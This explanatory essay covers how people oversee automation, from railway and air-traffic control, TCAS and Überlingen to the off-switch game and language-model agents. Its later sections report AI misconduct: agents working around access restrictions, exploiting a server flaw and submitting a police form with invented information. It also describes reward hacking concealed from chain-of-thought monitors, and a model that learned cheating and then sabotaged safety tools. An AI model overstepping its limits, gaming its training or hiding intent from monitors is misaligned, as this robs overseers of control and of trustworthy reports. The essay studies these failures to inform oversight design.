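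Railway controllers change trains' speeds, routes and platforms when something disrupts the timetable. In the most automated arrangement, AI monitors the traffic, chooses changes and carries them out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. In a joint arrangement, either the controller or the AI can propose a change for the other to check. The joint arrangement gives the controller more reason to follow individual trains. This matters because, if the AI failed, she would have to understand how a local change can spread delays through a dense network.

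In the air traffic application, supervisors split or merge airspace sectors as traffic and staffing change, but they have no integrated tool for this. The proposed AI would predict when a change is necessary and either recommend it or make it automatically. Its designers must therefore decide whether it should cross the boundary between analysis and action that the 2014 meta-analysis identified.

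In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue that supervising an autonomous AI system normally exceeds human abilities, because the operator is responsible for decisions she can't reconstruct and spends most of her time watching. Explanations might help her understand a decision, but they don't give her a more active role.

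Their alternative is to divide the AI into "interpretable primitives", small autonomous agents that each do a limited job the operator can understand. The operator sets the strategy and priorities and decides which agents to use. To find suitable jobs, researchers interview or observe operators and break their work down into goals, tasks and subtasks. They then rate the smallest subtasks on whether the purpose is clear, a person can follow the process, and the size is manageable. If a subtask rates poorly, they move up to the larger task that contains it.

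In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate for automation because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is a better one, since the operator can specify what information the AI needs and what rule it should follow. Here, the AI analyses the situation and the operator chooses the response.

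The proposal would give operators more practice at making decisions, but a collection of simple agents can still behave in complicated ways, and an operator directing dozens of them in an emergency could become overloaded. Dettling and colleagues include both risks in their rating criteria. They have not yet built or tested such a system, so it is unclear how much performance a railway would lose by using simple agents, or whether its controllers would recover better from failures.

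### Keeping the operator ready

Adaptive automation varies how much the machine does, for example by returning a task to the operator at set times or when her performance drops. According to the National Academies, experiments show that alternating between manual and automated control can reduce workload, improve engagement during the manual periods and help people keep their skills. The machine can also take control in an emergency, as a system on US Air Force fighters does when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent.

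Periods of manual control may help maintain an operator's skills more than her awareness during automated periods. The National Academies cite research in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the division of time between manual and automated control mainly affected workload. An hour of manual control each morning could keep her skills fresh without helping her notice a failure while the automation is running in the afternoon.

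If the machine decides when to change the arrangement, it may also surprise the operator and cause mode confusion. In *adaptable* automation, the operator makes the change herself. A 2021 review cited by the National Academies found that this generally led to better performance and lower workload than letting the machine decide, and that people preferred it, though few studies had compared the two. But the operator may be too busy to make a change when she most needs one. Operators could plan their manual practice for quiet periods and agree in advance on the few emergencies in which the machine may take over.

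Another approach is to reserve a necessary part of the task for the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated flying task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, which supports leaving the final action to the pilot. The operator's part has to require thought, because pressing "approve" after every recommendation would keep her busy without requiring her to understand the situation.

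Some researchers would rather stop designing around levels of automation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that supervisory control, adaptive automation and similar approaches all rely on such levels. As an alternative, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich propose interdependence analysis, which examines how people and machines can support each other in each part of a task. On a power grid, for example, the AI may be better at calculating the effect of disconnecting a line, but only the engineer may know that a repair crew is working nearby. Each therefore needs a way to tell the other what it knows before either acts.

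This is more useful to a designer than a numbered level of automation because it identifies the information that the operator and the automated system have to exchange. It would also show what the operator needs to see before she can take over. But it doesn't predict whether she will be paying attention, so designers still have to test how well people recover from realistic failures.

### Designing for different strengths

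A human backup is most valuable when she notices mistakes the machine misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* argues that designers should explicitly aim for this when people oversee AI. The researchers compared human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the groups were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have been right 78.0% of the time.

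The methods they tested fell far short of this. They tried 260 combinations of ways to choose between the human and AI answers, mostly based on confidence. Even with the best selection rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

Helping people before they answered also made them less accurate on questions the AI got wrong. In one method, the AI divided a question into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall human accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The AI had usually filled in most of the answers, so people were mainly reviewing its work. With another method, which offered up to three possible answers, accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

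These participants were recruited through an online platform, and the researchers caution that the comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. Trained operators might resist the AI's mistakes better. But the results with the first method resemble the trade-off in automation, since average performance was slightly better with the help while people corrected fewer of the machine's errors. As with explanations, designers therefore need to measure operators' accuracy separately on the cases the machine gets wrong.

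## Who should have the final say when operator and machine disagree?

An operator and a machine that detect different things will sometimes disagree, and in an emergency they may have no time to resolve the disagreement. Designers and regulators therefore have to decide beforehand whose command takes effect. In aviation, the answer varies by system. Airline pilots are supposed to follow the instructions of collision-avoidance systems, some flight controls limit what a pilot can command, and some fighter jets take control from the pilot just before they would hit the ground.

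### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were cruising on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS first warns the crew of traffic and, if the danger persists, issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

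BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account, reconstructs the last minute of both flights. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began descending. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

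The controller didn't know about the TCAS orders. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone system and the visual warning of conflicts. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the order, but he didn't take in the message, which partly overlapped with a call from another aircraft.

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. TCAS could reverse its orders only if one aircraft was already more than 100 feet past the other in the new direction. These two were at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so the Tupolev's unit ordered a steeper climb instead.

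The rules gave the Tupolev crew no clear answer. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described looking out and following the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions. The main procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left the choice to pilots' judgement. Yet the right rule, to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, was already in a 1997 training document quoted in a letter from ICAO (2002).

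### The rule change

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). The formal reason was an earlier near-collision over Japan, as ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains. In that incident, too, a crew manoeuvred against a TCAS order after a controller gave a conflicting instruction.

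ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The procedures also settle disagreements between machines, because warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS.

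TCAS advisories take priority over the controller's instructions partly because TCAS has better information at that moment. FlightGlobal reports that its data are faster and more accurate than the controller's radar, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Visual sightings are also unreliable, since the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the warning. The Tupolev's commander had said he could see the other aircraft, but the navigator expected it to pass beneath them, and the controller told the crew to look right when it was on the left.

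The other reason is coordination. TCAS gives the two aircraft paired orders, which work only if both pilots follow them. If each pilot instead tossed a coin to decide whether to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time.

The amended procedures still say that nothing in them prevents pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority". BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but said that she "has no better basis" for it than TCAS can give. This leaves a strong presumption in favour of obeying TCAS, with a narrow exception, which seems right. TCAS can't foresee every danger, but a pilot who treats its order as one input among several may fly into the path of another pilot who is obeying.

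### Do pilots follow the orders?

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from over nine million flight hours in Europe to measure how pilots responded to orders. Eight seconds after an order, pilots were following it correctly in 38% of cases and flying the opposite way in 34%. For orders that lasted at least 12 seconds, the eight-second figures were 55% and 18%.

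A textbook response would narrowly fail the eight-second test, because pilots have five seconds to react and a level aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) added a method that allows for this delay, and still concluded that pilots often responded incorrectly. They also found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

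Neither study investigated why pilots disobeyed, but the most common order, to level off, suggests one reason. About two-thirds of the orders were of this type, and TCAS can issue them even when the controller has separated the aircraft correctly, because it calculates the risk from their current speeds. For example, a pilot may be climbing fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, where she intends to stop. TCAS may order her to level off when she already knows she is about to. She may therefore dismiss the order, although she could be wrong about which aircraft caused it.

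Airbus has a mode in which the autopilot flies the TCAS advisory. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s offer it. The mode avoids the delay while a pilot reacts. It also means that the aircraft follows the advisory if the pilot does nothing, which it ordinarily would not.

### Hard and soft limits

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and structural load. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed while the protections are working normally. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits, an approach Airways describes as "command, don't constrain". Warnings sound and the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches these limits, but she can still exceed them.

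The usual argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to exceed them to avoid hitting a mountain. Airliners' protections limit the load in a pull-up to about 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal gravity. According to Aviation Today (1999), soft limits would let a pilot facing terrain pull 5 g if she thought it necessary. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft evaluation for a pilots' union, argued that a load above 3.8 g might damage the structure, but less than a collision with a mountain would.

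His argument applies only when the wings can produce the extra lift. The maximum load rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight can pull about 4 g at 240 knots but only 2.25 g at 180. At 180 knots it would stall before it reached the 2.5 g limit, and pulling harder would deepen the stall. A hard limit on the wing's angle to the airflow helps here, because a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back without judging how far is safe.

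The accident figures don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% lower for the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. But it includes the 777 and 787 in this group, so the figure seems to combine aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft ones. Other improvements in newer aircraft may also explain part of the difference. An industry safety programme described in SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for envelope protection in new designs but accepts either hard or soft limits.

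Hard limits also depend on accurate data about the aircraft's state. If false sensor readings trigger the wrong response, as they did with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the pilot needs a way to overrule the machine. Airbus says that its normal protections survive any single failure but that some or all may be lost after several. The pilot then has the final say again, possibly during an emergency.

### Taking control at the last moment

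The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on F-16 and F-35 fighters is designed to protect pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict where the aircraft is going. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it starts a recovery "at the last instant". According to India Strategic, the system prompts the pilot to act, takes control if she doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

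Intervening earlier would be a bad design for a fighter. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, a system that simply compared expected harm would intervene whenever the risk of a crash exceeded about 0.1%. An intervention at that threshold would be unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000. Fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, so they would come to see the system as a nuisance. Waiting adds little risk as long as the aircraft can still recover, and it gives the pilot more time to pull up herself. By the last moment, the system hardly needs to infer her intent, because almost no pilot means to hit the ground.

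TCAS relies on a pilot to react, so it has to issue its orders earlier than a system that acts on its own. The outcome is less certain at that point, so some of the orders will be unnecessary.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two pilots died in crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, but the system saved two others within four months of entering service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the counts date from different times. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the survivors, a trainee who had lost consciousness under high g-forces. A rule about whose judgement is better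 could not have saved that pilot unless the machine was able to act alone.

These counts come from the system's developers and don't show how often it interrupts a manoeuvre that the pilot had under control. Whether pilots are willing to accept the system presumably depends on how often that happens as much as on how many lives it saves.

### The off-switch game

In these designs, people fix the machine's authority in advance. A more capable machine might calculate for itself whether to accept a human veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would have a reason to accept one. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the person can switch it off.

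Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its operator and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting without consulting her is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

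value of deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring to the person is worth more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. Even if she is wrong a quarter of the time, deferring to her is worth 3.75, so the robot still benefits from consulting her. But the threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
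|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never better |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person communicates her preferences to the robot: if she is fallible, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough. In the first row of the table, the robot is quite unsure but would still ignore someone who was wrong half the time.

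Sometimes the machine should have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates its knowledge will be less useful.

The worked example uses the same error rate for good and bad actions, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly assume that people err less when more is at stake. That assumption is reasonable for someone with time to think. In a cockpit, the decisions with the highest stakes are often unexpected and must be made in a few seconds, so pilots may err more when mistakes matter most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs.

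The game also ignores any harm from waiting. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7, so it beats acting alone only if the delay lowers that value by less than 4.7. And the game assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

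As with the rule for when a machine should ask, the most serious problem is that the robot may be confident and wrong. If it wrongly calculates a 99% chance that an action is good, it will overrule a person who is right 97% of the time. The game is a good argument for building machines that represent their uncertainty accurately, but a poor argument for letting a machine decide whether its off switch works.

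### What should decide authority?

The aviation designs and the game both suggest that who should have the final say depends on four conditions: how much time there is, who has better information, how bad each kind of error would be, and whether the action can be reversed. The table applies these conditions to TCAS, Auto GCAS and the airliner diversions in NASA's simulations.

| | Aircraft on a collision course | Fighter about to hit the ground | Airliner diverting to another airport |
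|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Under a minute | Almost none | Usually minutes |
| Better information | TCAS | Auto GCAS, if the pilot is disoriented or unconscious | Each has some that the other lacks |
| Cost if the machine wrongly prevails | Usually an unnecessary climb or descent | A brief, unwanted pull-up | A worse airport for the passengers |
| Cost if the human wrongly prevails | A collision | A crash | A worse airport for the passengers |
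| Can the machine's action be reversed? | Usually | Usually | Not easily after landing |
| Who should prevail | The machine, with a narrow exception | The machine, briefly | The operator |

Time matters most when it is too short for the operator to form a judgement. A disagreement is useful when there are a few minutes to consider it, because it can reveal something the operator or machine has missed. If there are only a few seconds, a clear rule is better than a discussion, even if the rule is occasionally wrong. The Tupolev's crew spent part of their last half-minute discussing whether to climb or descend.

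If only one side's action can be undone, that is a reason to give that side the final say. A machine may reasonably stop a train without permission, since the operator can start it again. However, designers have to consider the combined effect of repeated actions, such as MCAS's repeated movements of the stabiliser.

The conditions can also change during a single operation. A pilot normally has better information than Auto GCAS about where she wants to go, but not after she loses consciousness. Designers can allow for this by giving the machine authority over a narrow action, under conditions the operator knows in advance, and returning control afterwards. If they give the operator the final say instead, she needs enough time and information to use it, and a control that works even when the machine computes a high probability that she is wrong.

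## Can people read the intentions of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, running commands or filling in web forms, until it judges that a task is finished. Operators of earlier machines had to set modes or call up plays that designers had prepared, but an engineer in a power grid control room can ask an agent to find out why a line keeps overheating. The agent answers with a plan in ordinary sentences and can describe each step as it works.

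This resembles the open discussion of goals that NASA's researchers wanted between pilots and automation, but the agent's behaviour comes from training, and no written rules fully determine it. Boeing's engineers could work out from the specification what MCAS would do with a false sensor reading, but nobody can work out in the same way what the agent will do if the maintenance database denies it access. It may stop, ask the engineer or look for another way in, and the last possibility may not appear in its plan.

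### Predicting where a model will fail

People decide what to delegate to a model partly from what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting how a model would perform, across 79 kinds of task. People learned whether a model had answered one question correctly, then guessed whether it would get another right. Their guesses followed consistent patterns that often didn't match where the models succeeded. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

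A better model can produce worse results because people delegate more to it. Suppose one mistake cancels out the value of 20 correct answers. An operator trusts a weak model with only 20 easy tasks, and it gets them all right, for a gain of 20. A stronger model impresses her, so she gives it 80 tasks, but she has a worse idea of where it fails. It gets 74 right and 6 wrong, for a net loss of 46.

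In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found no level of difficulty at which either the models never erred or people reliably caught the errors, so keeping to easy tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. Newer models more often gave plausible wrong answers, whereas earlier ones had often avoided answering. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

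All three studies tested models that are now old, so their error rates are out of date, but people probably still judge a model as they would a person. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem can usually count the items in a list, and it is natural to expect the same of a model.

The studies also used single questions, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete 200 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, although it may notice and correct some mistakes. An operator needs to predict how an agent will act as well as whether it will succeed. The engineer may correctly predict that the agent will find the cause of the overheating without foreseeing that it will use someone else's password to do so.

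### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can reveal an agent's intentions before its actions do. If the engineer's agent writes that it could reuse an access token it found in a log file, someone can stop it before it does. Agents produce too much text for her to read it all, so developers use other models to monitor it for signs of trouble.

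OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes ways to measure how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning. One is to change something in the task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not stay this readable if developers change training methods or build larger models.

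A model's reasoning may leave out what drives its actions, even when it looks sincere. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. One possible explanation was that the model thought it was in a simulation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that this wasn't a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway, so its belief about the simulation can't fully explain what it did. Someone who had read only the original reasoning might have expected a clear warning to stop it.

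The same assessment found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions. An agent's reasoning can mislead an operator even when the agent isn't trying to deceive her, much as people give honest but mistaken accounts of why they did something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task among the problems to fix.

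### How training can hide a shortcut

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. An accident at Google shows why it is unwise to penalise a model for writing about the shortcut in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, wording associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that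 the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An example with invented scores shows why this happens. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, honest work earns 6, and mentioning a shortcut loses 5.

| What the model does | Score if the grader can't see the reasoning | Score if the grader can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 5 |
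| Takes the shortcut silently | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than a shortcut the model mentions, as the designers would want. But a shortcut it doesn't mention scores higher than either, so training favours silence. Attempts that happen to leave out the telltale words score higher, and training makes them more common, even if the model never decides to hide anything.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, though it comes from only one small run. Google has responded by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

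A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as their signs did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from 11 to 46. The other 80 would still be mentioned, so the reasoning would remain worth reading, but finding no mention of a shortcut would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

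Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that investigators might then wrongly conclude that bad behaviour was unintentional, because the reasoning contains no sign of intent. Developers may also use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could inherit the habit of leaving intent out of its reasoning. The same critique notes that the immediate damage is limited because Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

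A model may also be able to control its reasoning when it has an incentive to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because there was no test for the ability yet. Having the ability doesn't mean that the model uses it to hide anything. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may change. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after each round of training, as they would test a sensor after a repair.

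### When an agent meets a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites and servers when it couldn't reach its goal directly. In some cases, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used URL shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a website. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) identifies the server as a university's and the form as a police tip form, which Claude filled in with invented information.

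Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and much less serious than that of the cybersecurity incidents, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

An operator could have fully understood Claude's goal in these cases and still been surprised by what it did. In the example of the overheating line, the engineer and the agent both want to find the cause. But she regards the maintenance database's denial of access as a decision somebody made, while the agent may treat it as an obstacle. In the terms of the earlier sections, the agent's goal is legible but its way of reaching it isn't predictable. A plan to "retrieve the maintenance records" doesn't help her, because the agent could carry it out either by asking permission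 or by breaking in.

Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of cases or the share of runs in which they occurred, so operators can't tell from it how often to expect them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's own figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which attempts to get around restrictions made up under 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic's monitors checked. Even at a rate that low, an organisation whose agents produce 10 million outputs a month could have several hundred attempts.

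### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed field data concern Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

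These two trends are consistent with each other. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to watch and step in, as in supervisory control. Experienced users may have learned where the agent goes wrong, or they may have become complacent about everything except obvious mistakes. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the share of the agent's bad actions that users caught.

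Approval rates also don't show how carefully users supervise an agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure would result if 93% of the requests were harmless and users refused the rest, but also if users approved almost everything by reflex and refused a few at random. Researchers could distinguish the two by inserting a few clearly improper requests that would do no harm if approved, and counting how many of them users refuse.

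The agent also supervises itself to some extent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging because the agent's questions can reach users who aren't watching. But an agent that is confident and wrong rarely asks, and Claude mostly kept going in the cases described in Anthropic's October report.

Programmers can usually test code before using it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Many other operators lack these safeguards. Grid operators, for example, cannot undo a blackout by restoring an earlier version of the grid. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. An operator who returns after 45 minutes has to reconstruct what the agent did from the agent's own account, which may be incomplete.

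### What developers say their models will do

A published description of how a model is meant to behave might help operators who can't predict it from experience or fully rely on its reasoning. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Model Spec also contains a chain of command that determines whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree.

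Several provisions of OpenAI's Model Spec bear directly on the incidents above. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the action or acting indirectly. Under the spec, a model should also make its actions legible and support correction and shutdown. It should treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

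The Model Spec also says that a model inferring a user's intent should consider how she might respond to facts she has overlooked, and raise them with her. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If the engineer asks for a report on the overheating line, the agent can suggest lowering the line's load, but it shouldn't lower the load just because it is confident she would agree.

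Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on character. It sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and gives priority to not undermining human oversight. Otherwise, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code is closer to a list of priorities. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

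| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Five values, with a chain of command | Character and judgement, with a few absolute limits | A ranking with human control at the top |
| If a restriction blocks the task | Don't circumvent it, even indirectly | Report that the task can't be done rather than subvert a safeguard | Fail the task rather than work around the rules |
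| If people want to stop the model | Support shutdown and correction | Object openly if necessary, but don't resist | Accept shutdown |

The three documents agree most closely that an agent should give up on a task rather than break through a restriction, which is the point that matters most to an operator. Claude's workarounds were therefore not what Anthropic intended, and a user who had read the constitution would have wrongly expected Claude to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. For now, these documents are more useful for judging a model's conduct than for predicting it.

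They are also of little use if a developer deliberately hides how its model behaves. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave some users weakened answers without telling them (Fortune, 2026). Other restrictions, such as those on biology, openly passed requests to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". That seems right, because even a rare hidden restriction gives every user reason to wonder whether a poor answer was the model's best attempt.

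### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

A fixed rule is easy to predict and check. If an agent must stop and report whenever a system refuses it access, the engineer knows what will happen at the maintenance database without knowing how the model thinks, and a tester can count the violations. The rule also makes it harder for the agent, or someone trying to manipulate it, to argue that a particular case is an exception.

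But designers can only write rules for situations they foresee. Suppose they haven't planned for the agent losing access after updating the safe limits for 20 of 40 power lines. If it stops there, the control room has a mixture of old and new limits, which may be worse than either set. An agent with good judgement would warn the engineer at once and, if it still had permission, restore the old values.

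Anthropic's constitution argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves no purpose may teach it a broader lesson about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone mentions a difficult feeling might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person. The argument depends on how far training on one kind of situation carries over to others.

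There is evidence that what a model learns in training can carry over to very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from acting. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. These findings support teaching models the reasons for good behaviour, and suggest that a model drilled on a rule may learn to recognise the test.

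A model that learns one bad behaviour can also develop others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

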